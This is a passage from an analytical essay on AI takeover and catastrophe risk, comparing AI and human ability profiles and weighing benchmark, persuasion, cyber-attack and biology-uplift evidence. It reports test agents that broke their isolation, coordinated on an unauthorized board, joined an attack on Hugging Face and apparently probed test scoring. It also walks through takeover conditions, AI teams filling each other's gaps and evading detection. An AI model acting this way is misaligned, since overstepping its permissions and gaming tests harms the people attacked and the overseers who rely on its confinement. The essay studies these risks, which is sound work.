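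Jedlička criticizes her scenario, like gradual disempowerment, for including only feedback that makes things worse. This is a little unfair, since she allows for partial recoveries and says it is uncertain how different kinds of feedback interact. She is less convincing on the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects. Interconnection explains why a collapse could be global, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild.

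This argument concerns catastrophe rather than takeover. Nobody needs to be in control after a collapse, including the AI systems.

### People who supply the planning

An AI system that can't plan can still be dangerous if people do the planning. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that combine advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. If people decide what to attack, when to act and how to avoid attention, the system needs only the advanced capability. The makers of the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, supplied the goals and the understanding of politics that the worm lacked.

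Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate misuse from cases where AI pursues its own goals, because those cases typically assume AGI or superintelligence. As an example of misuse, they cite researchers who showed that an AI system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system could do little besides design molecules, and people would still have had to make and use the weapons.

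In the six-ability example, the AI system scores 9 in hacking and 8 in persuasion, but it is too weak at planning and physical action for the takeover described earlier. Humans score 8 in planning and 9 in physical action. If the AI system and humans worked together, each doing what they do best, they would meet every condition, though neither does so alone. The argument works because the two profiles are incomparable. If humans were at least as good at everything, the system could add only speed, numbers or lower costs.

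As with the capability thresholds for biology, a comparison remains, but only with what the system's users could do without it.

Human partners can defect, however. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has an independent 5% chance of revealing it. A plan that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret. If AI systems replace 95 of them, the chance rises to 77%. The risk of defection is therefore a strong objection to plans that need many people, but it gets weaker as AI takes over more of the work. Kulveit and colleagues' point about soldiers also applies, since machines built to obey wouldn't refuse an order that human troops might refuse.

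People who seized power this way would be in control, so this would not be an AI takeover, although everyone else might lose their freedom permanently. This would become an AI takeover if the rulers came to rely on systems they could no longer direct or switch off.

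## Whether weak abilities hold strong ones back

An AI system that is excellent at hacking but poor at planning could be dangerous because it hacks well or harmless because it plans poorly. Much of the disagreement over takeover and catastrophe is about which of these outcomes to expect. If a harm requires every ability on a list, the weakest one limits the danger, and improving the others doesn't increase it. If any one of the abilities is enough to cause the harm, the danger depends only on the strongest.

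### Minimum, average and maximum

Three ways of combining scores match three views of how abilities work together. The minimum suits a task that fails if any ability is missing. The average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, point for point. The maximum suits a task that any single ability can accomplish. In the six-ability example, they give these results:

| Rule | Humans | AI system | Higher score |
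|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 6 | 2 | Humans |
| Average | 6.83 | 6.33 | Humans |
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | Tie |

Which improvements to worry about also depends on the rule. If the AI system's hacking score rose from 9 to 10, its minimum would stay at 2, its average would rise by 0.17 and its maximum would overtake the human maximum. If its physical action score rose from 2 to 3 instead, its minimum would rise by one point, its average would rise by the same 0.17 and its maximum would not change.

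Like the average, the minimum and maximum assume a common scale. The minimum treats the AI system's 2 in physical action as lower than its 5 in planning, which makes sense only if points in both abilities measure the same thing. A new scale for hacking that changed the AI system's 9 to a 10 and left the human's 6 the same would break the tie in the last row, even though neither had become better at hacking.

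A danger set avoids this problem because it compares each ability only with the level needed for the harm. In the earlier takeover example, the AI system's bottlenecks are planning and physical action. It has no bottlenecks for the attack on the power grid, because it is good enough at hacking and planning, and the attack doesn't require physical action, its weakest ability. The lowest numbers in a system's profile are therefore not necessarily its bottlenecks.

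### Limits outside the AI system

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of the bottleneck view in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They consider "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and use capability and power instead (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organizations to keep most control even when AI is far more capable than it is now.

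Their reason is that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) divides the path from a new capability to its effect on society into four stages. Developers build a model, they turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. A better model does little to speed up the last stage, even if it can improve its own design.

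They also argue that AI tends to speed up the wrong parts of a job. Earlier technology has already made many tasks faster, and regulation or another outside constraint often still holds the work up. In fields where people compete, such as law, both sides may simply use AI to produce more.

Kelly's essay for The Technium uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back scientific progress. He argues that learning how cells age takes experiments, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism to get the results sooner. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the processes they model only because they leave something out.

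These are good reasons to expect AI to transform the economy more slowly than its test scores improve, but weaker reasons to expect safety. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and doctors before using AI for diagnosis, but someone using AI to attack the hospital's network doesn't need their permission. Slow institutions may even help attackers, because a utility that takes ten years to replace its old software leaves the flaws in place all that time.

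In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about jobs depends on how slowly AI spreads, while their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, so a reader could accept the first and reject the second. They also say their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

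Kelly's argument likewise applies to some abilities more than others. It is strongest for a new pathogen, whose designers would have to test it on living things. It is weaker for hacking, because a hacker can try an attack on a copy of the target's software and see the result in seconds, and for existing weapons, because someone using one doesn't have to discover anything. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery significantly and denies only that progress will be instant.

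### Filling the gaps

A weak ability holds a system back only if nothing else can supply what is missing. A language model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one without a body can pay someone to carry a package. AI systems can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Kelly's comparison with physical machines supports this point more than he intended, since he grants that machines as a class beat an individual human. If AI systems worked together, their combined abilities could matter for a takeover.

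Suppose the AI system from the six-ability example works with two specialized systems, one that plans and one that controls robots. If they coordinate perfectly, the team's level at each ability is that of the member best at it.

| Ability | Humans | Original system | Planner | Robot controller | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Biology | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Persuasion | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
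| AI research | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Long-term planning | 8 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Physical action | 9 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the three systems is incomparable with humans, but the team dominates humans. The team also meets every condition for the takeover, though no single system does.

Perfect coordination is a strong assumption. If misunderstandings and delays lower the team's score on every ability by one point, the scores become 8, 6, 7, 6, 8 and 9. The team still dominates humans, but it can no longer carry out the takeover, because the takeover requires a persuasion score of 8 and the team's is now 7.

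Some gaps in an AI system's abilities are harder to fill than others. A courier doesn't need to know what is in the package, but someone hired to plan a crime has to know what the crime is, and may go to the police. An AI system that plans badly may fail to notice that it needs a planner, or may choose a bad one. If people fill the gap, that part of the work slows to human speed.

British government teams had some success combining AI models' abilities in cyber defence tests. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that the strongest results came from giving each model a narrow job within a structured process, and that the design of that process mattered more than the choice of model. In a separate exercise, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, had several leading models look for weaknesses in a system and found that they had different strengths.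 Combining models can therefore help. In the first case, however, people designed the process and kept a human expert involved in anything important. The results show that models can fill narrow roles well, but not whether they could organize such a team themselves.

Defenders can also compensate for their weak abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human abilities have always come more from mastering tools than from biology, so better AI often makes people more capable too. Comparing an AI system that has every available helper with people who have none would be as misleading as the reverse.

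### Persuasion against expert humans

The clearest evidence that one strong ability can produce a real effect comes from persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

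The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 people the researchers analysed individually was reliably more persuasive than AI.

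One experiment tested where the AI's advantage came from. The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. The AI also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

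So the models beat the debaters by supplying more information, faster, without needing to be better at every part of persuasion. Inaccuracy hardly held them back in these conversations, though it would be a serious problem in an encyclopedia. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants largely couldn't tell them apart.

However, the researchers had already supplied everything else the persuader needed. Participants had agreed to take part, were paid, and read the messages for a median of 14 minutes. Outside the experiment, an AI system has to reach people and keep their attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from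 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The result counts slightly against this, since donors did give up money, but giving a few pence to a well-known charity is very different from handing over a password. Their prediction is also about humans who can work in teams with simple automated tools, whereas the study had the canvassers work alone and blocked copying and pasting.

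A more informative experiment would raise the stakes and remove some of the help. For example, office workers could agree to security tests at some point in the coming year. An AI or a human professional would then ask them to break a real rule, chosen so that breaking it does no harm. The AI would have to get the workers' attention, and they would have a reason to refuse.

### Attacks with many steps

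Hacking a large organization takes more steps than changing someone's mind in a single conversation. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to test whether AI models can complete a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, both this attack and a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system require models to combine different kinds of capability over long sequences of actions.

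The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and finishing an average of 22 steps. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 3 of 10.

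When a task has many steps, a small chance of failure at each one can add up to a large chance of failing overall. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each to finish 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60% of the time. But a model that was certain to succeed at 31 steps and had a 30% chance at the remaining one would also finish 30% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the completion rate alone whether a model has one serious bottleneck or is a little unreliable everywhere. A record of where each attempt stopped would help distinguish these cases. With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could also be due to chance.

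The industrial simulation, "Cooling Tower", shows how a bottleneck can hide other abilities. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The failure therefore revealed little about its skill with that equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Attackers can also make up for a weakness by spending more. In April, the model kept improving as the institute let it generate more text, up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments). Some apparent gaps in ability may therefore only reflect a limited budget.

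These results show that current models can combine enough abilities to complete a long attack on a small network, once someone has given them a goal and a way in. But nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In July the AI Security Institute said its simulations still lacked active defenders. A model that is careless about detection could succeed in these tests and fail against a company with a competent security team. The institute plans to add real-time monitoring and responses, which would show whether stealth is the ability the models lack.

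The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence from outside a simulation. The OpenAI agents under test were supposed to be isolated from one another. But METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The agents cooperated without anyone organizing them, which weakens the objection that trouble coordinating would hold AI systems back. But agents from one developer are likely to share weaknesses, so their cooperation is better evidence that many agents can do more than one than that different systems can make up for each other's weaknesses.

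It is harder to say what stopped the agents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. Human institutions regained control, but OpenAI took a week to identify the source, and it was unusually well placed to act because it was running the agents itself. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. They don't seem to have been trying to gain lasting power, so the incident can't show whether they could have kept it.

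### When other work sets the pace

In biology, strong test results have not translated so easily into laboratory success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off, while the rest could use only the internet.

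Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These numbers are so small that the difference means very little. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though this could also have been chance. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

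The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the group without AI to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The AI group tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. We would expect this difference if manual skill is a bottleneck. Participants in the laboratory trial also rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching someone do it.

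But hands-on skill may not have been the only limit. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so the models' knowledge was a limit too. Participants may also have asked poor questions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Newer models could improve on some of these weaknesses, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI can help now.

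A larger trial could distinguish between the explanations by adding a technician who follows the participants' instructions exactly but gives no advice. If AI helped much more when a technician did the physical work, that would suggest that a lack of hands-on skill had limited the participants. If AI still made little difference, the problem would more likely be the advice or the way people asked for it. The result would matter for misuse because a group with a trained technician already has the hands-on skill that novices lack.

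Software development shows a similar gap between a fast ability and the finished result, even though it involves no physical lab work. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that they also found more new applications without a corresponding rise in total use.

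One possible explanation is that the work AI doesn't speed up limits the overall pace, as described earlier for AI research. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, speeding it up by 180% would produce only 30% more releases. Another possibility is that developers are making more small changes, which count as activity but don't bring a release closer.

Some of the slow work also requires knowledge that the AI lacks. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised an AI system as it wrote scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid.

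These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of ordinary economic work. They are less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker can skip much of what slows a company down. A program for breaking into a network may only have to work once, rather than reliably for thousands of customers, and its victims don't have to choose to use it.

### Changing one ability at a time

Most of these studies compare whole AI systems, or people with and without AI, so they can't isolate the effect of a weak ability. Hackenburg's team slowed the AI down, which changed one advantage and kept the rest of the system almost the same. Researchers could do something similar for planning, the ability most likely to be a hidden requirement in an attack.

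Researchers could have three kinds of team attack a simulated network with active defenders. The percentages below are invented, and show how often each kind of team would succeed under three explanations.

| Team | The AI's planning is the bottleneck | The AI has no serious bottleneck | Something else is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| AI system with an expert human planner | 40% | 40% | 10% |
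| Expert human planner with ordinary tools | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The third team tests whether the human expert could carry out the attack without help. If the results matched the first column, researchers could replace the human planner with a second AI system. A success rate near 40% would show that AI systems can fill this gap for each other, and a rate near 10% would suggest that they still need people. Each team would need many attempts. With ten, the difference between 10% and 40% is one success against four, which could easily be luck, but with fifty it would be five against twenty, which is much less likely to be chance.

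The researchers would also have to vary the defence. If no one were watching the network, a system that set off every alarm could look as dangerous as one that set off none. If the defenders had AI, they might notice mistakes that a human team would miss, and a weakness that made no difference in the first test could decide the outcome.

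## Whether AI abilities rise together

A weak ability that holds an AI system back today may not do so for long. If AI abilities rise together, a system that gets better at hacking also gets better at planning, and the period in which neither AI systems nor humans are better at everything could be short. Arguments from overall superiority would then regain much of their force. If abilities rise separately, progress in hacking is little evidence of progress in planning, and each ability has to be assessed on its own. Chalmers's premise that programming ability brings other abilities with it also depends on whether abilities rise together.

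### How researchers find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence (g), explained the pattern. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores. Researchers now use the same method on AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

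Suppose four successive models take three tests that have no maximum score. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Coding | Science | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 15 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 20 |

The analyst first puts the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In this example, the four models score −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 on every test. Next, the analyst finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum is the first principal component, and if its weights are all positive, researchers usually interpret it as a general factor. Here it captures 100% of the variation, because one number per model reproduces the whole table.

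Real scores don't line up so neatly. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, where 1 means the scores move in perfect step and 0 means they have no linear relation, the first component's share of the variation is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

With five tests and a correlation of 0.71 between them, the general factor explains 77% of the variance. This share also depends on the number of tests. A correlation of 0.5 gives 75% with two tests, 60% with five and 51% with forty, so a lower share in a study with more tests doesn't necessarily mean a weaker general factor.

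### What the benchmarks show

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 openly available models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues also used simple benchmark scores and data from much weaker models to predict GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act as an agent. This is better evidence of generality than the 80% figure, because the agent tasks weren't among the eight benchmarks.

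Other analyses also find a large first factor, though its size varies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that one factor explains 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), it took three factors to explain 82%.

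Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the first component may largely be a proxy for model size.

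The trend over time is worth keeping when forecasting AI risk because it shows that the measured abilities have risen together, though it doesn't show why. For example, a child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but teaching a child more words doesn't make the child taller.

Krakauer found slight signs that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among those from mid-2024, and 64% among later ones, by which time models trained to reason at length had arrived. But these groups contained only eight, seven and four models, and the factor still explained over 90% when he pooled them all. The later models also scored closer to the maximum on some of these tests, which left smaller differences for a common factor to explain.

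### One ability or many separate efforts

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a larger set of benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working as agents but bad at vision and, more surprisingly, at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the nickname "Claudiness".

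The post describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for that work. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

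In a contingent world, a developer could keep a model bad at designing pathogens by not training it to do so, and abilities that nobody pays for would lag behind. In a deep world, the model would gain that dangerous ability along with the useful ones. But even in a contingent world, commercial demand could produce many of the abilities a takeover requires. For example, companies want agents that can complete long projects, so they have a reason to pay for better planning.

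### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch uses this agreement to justify combining benchmarks into its index.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index adapts a method from educational testing, which can compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

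1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the available results, then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

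Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. But neither model is better at everything. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Their successors show a similar pattern on other tests. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, but GPT-6.2 Astra led on a preliminary robotics benchmark by 79 to 75. These gaps are small compared with the 36 points on Epoch's index between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. A single score describes differences between generations of models well but differences between rival models poorly.

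The index is also a poor guide to dangerous specialized systems. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialized model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its domain. A model also needs intermediate scores on at least four benchmarks to be included, so a system that only designs proteins might not appear at all.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. A ten-point gain at one level needn't be as much progress as a ten-point gain at another. The index can still help forecast benchmark scores, but it can't by itself show that AI is improving at a steady rate.

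### Why the factor leaves humans out

A score that ranks AI models doesn't show where humans belong among them. Suppose a person takes the three tests in the invented table and scores 50 on coding, 40 on science and 95 on visual puzzles. The person falls halfway between Models B and C on coding, halfway between A and B on science, and far above D on visual puzzles. No single position in the ranking fits this person, even though one factor explains all the variation among the models.

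The factor also doesn't show how long the models would stay behind the person at puzzles. Each model scores 20 points higher than the last in coding and science but only 5 points higher in puzzles. At that rate, the sixteenth model after D would be the first to beat the person at puzzles, although Model C was already ahead on the other two tests. The first step of the analysis removed this difference in speed by giving every test the same spread. Abilities can therefore be perfectly correlated across models and still pass the human level at very different times.

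*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tried to place people and AI models together on Epoch's scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, so the lab had to leave eight benchmarks that people find easy out of its single-index version. It then fitted a second version with four separate abilities.

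| Ability | AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably ahead of average people, behind experts |
| Science knowledge and reasoning | Ahead of every human group |
| Work as an agent | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Behind, but nobody had tested the newest models |

The lab's human groups ranged from average people to committees of experts. On one set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. The lab cautions that this lead reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science.

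The estimates for people are uncertain because the lab had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models were still behind average people on abstract puzzles.

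The four-ability version also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The lab tried an alternative in which each benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation didn't converge on an answer, so we can't tell from these scores whether weak abilities hold back strong ones.

### Abilities that did not move

The ten-ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues shows where GPT-5 gained on GPT-4. Each ability counts for up to 10 points.

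| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Seven abilities improved, some of them enormously, and three did not change, though two models are too few to establish a pattern.

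Factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every model shares. If all models score zero on a test, their scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests, and analysts have to leave the test out. The abilities most likely to separate AI from people are therefore the least likely to count as evidence against a general factor. The benchmarks in these analyses also consist mostly of short computer tasks, so they provide little evidence about physical skill or projects that last for months.

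In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a finer set of categories. They rated the demands of individual test questions on 18 scales and built ability profiles for 15 language models. Newer models were generally better than older ones, but not on every ability.

### How fast a gap can close

The clearest recent example of a gap closing comes from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.37%, or 0.50% in the foundation's revised figures.

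By July the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 then raised it to 30.2%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard test set-up. Astra scored 99.9% in a set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

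The scoring rule makes the early gap look larger than it was. The score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between the number of actions a good human player needs and the number the model needs, so a model that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human would score only 25%. The best models in March still did very badly, but a score of 0.37% doesn't mean they had less than a hundredth of a person's ability.

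Part of the gap came from how the foundation ran the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the official rules, which discarded its reasoning after each action. With two settings that let it keep its reasoning and summarize earlier steps, it scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores may not be fully comparable, since they imply a nearly fivefold gain, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a threefold one. As with tests for dangerous capabilities, a low score may understate what a model can do.

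It is less clear whether these gains extend to other tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and so may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It worked out the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on a particular genre of puzzle, though his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

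If that explanation is right, Opus 5's rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 is what we would expect in Epoch's contingent world. That would be only partly reassuring, because a gap that developers can measure and train for may close within months, even if no improvement in general ability closes it. Confidence based on a particular weakness, such as poor planning, therefore depends on whether developers have a good test for it and a reason to improve it. Gaps in abilities that are slow or expensive to test are more likely to last.

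### Tests that could settle it

Better evidence would come from giving AI systems and people the same broad set of tasks and repeating the comparison every few months. The DeepMind framework described earlier would do part of this with its sample of adults, but it covers only cognitive faculties and would also need to include experts and teams. The tasks should also include physical work, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine, and long projects, such as running a small business for a year. Researchers should keep the tasks on which every model scores zero, because the first scores above zero would be especially informative.

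A test to distinguish Epoch AI's two worlds would need some tasks that are secret and unlike anything developers train for. Suppose a new model gains ten points on familiar tasks. A similar gain on the secret tasks would suggest that one underlying ability had improved, while no gain would suggest that the developer had worked on each improvement separately. Epoch AI proposes a test of this kind but notes that outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

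Long projects raise a further problem because a year-long test gives no result until the developer has probably replaced the model. Researchers could check whether older models' scores on tasks of a day or a week predicted how they did over a year. If so, short tests could give some warning about newer models; otherwise, the evidence on long-term planning would always be about a year out of date.
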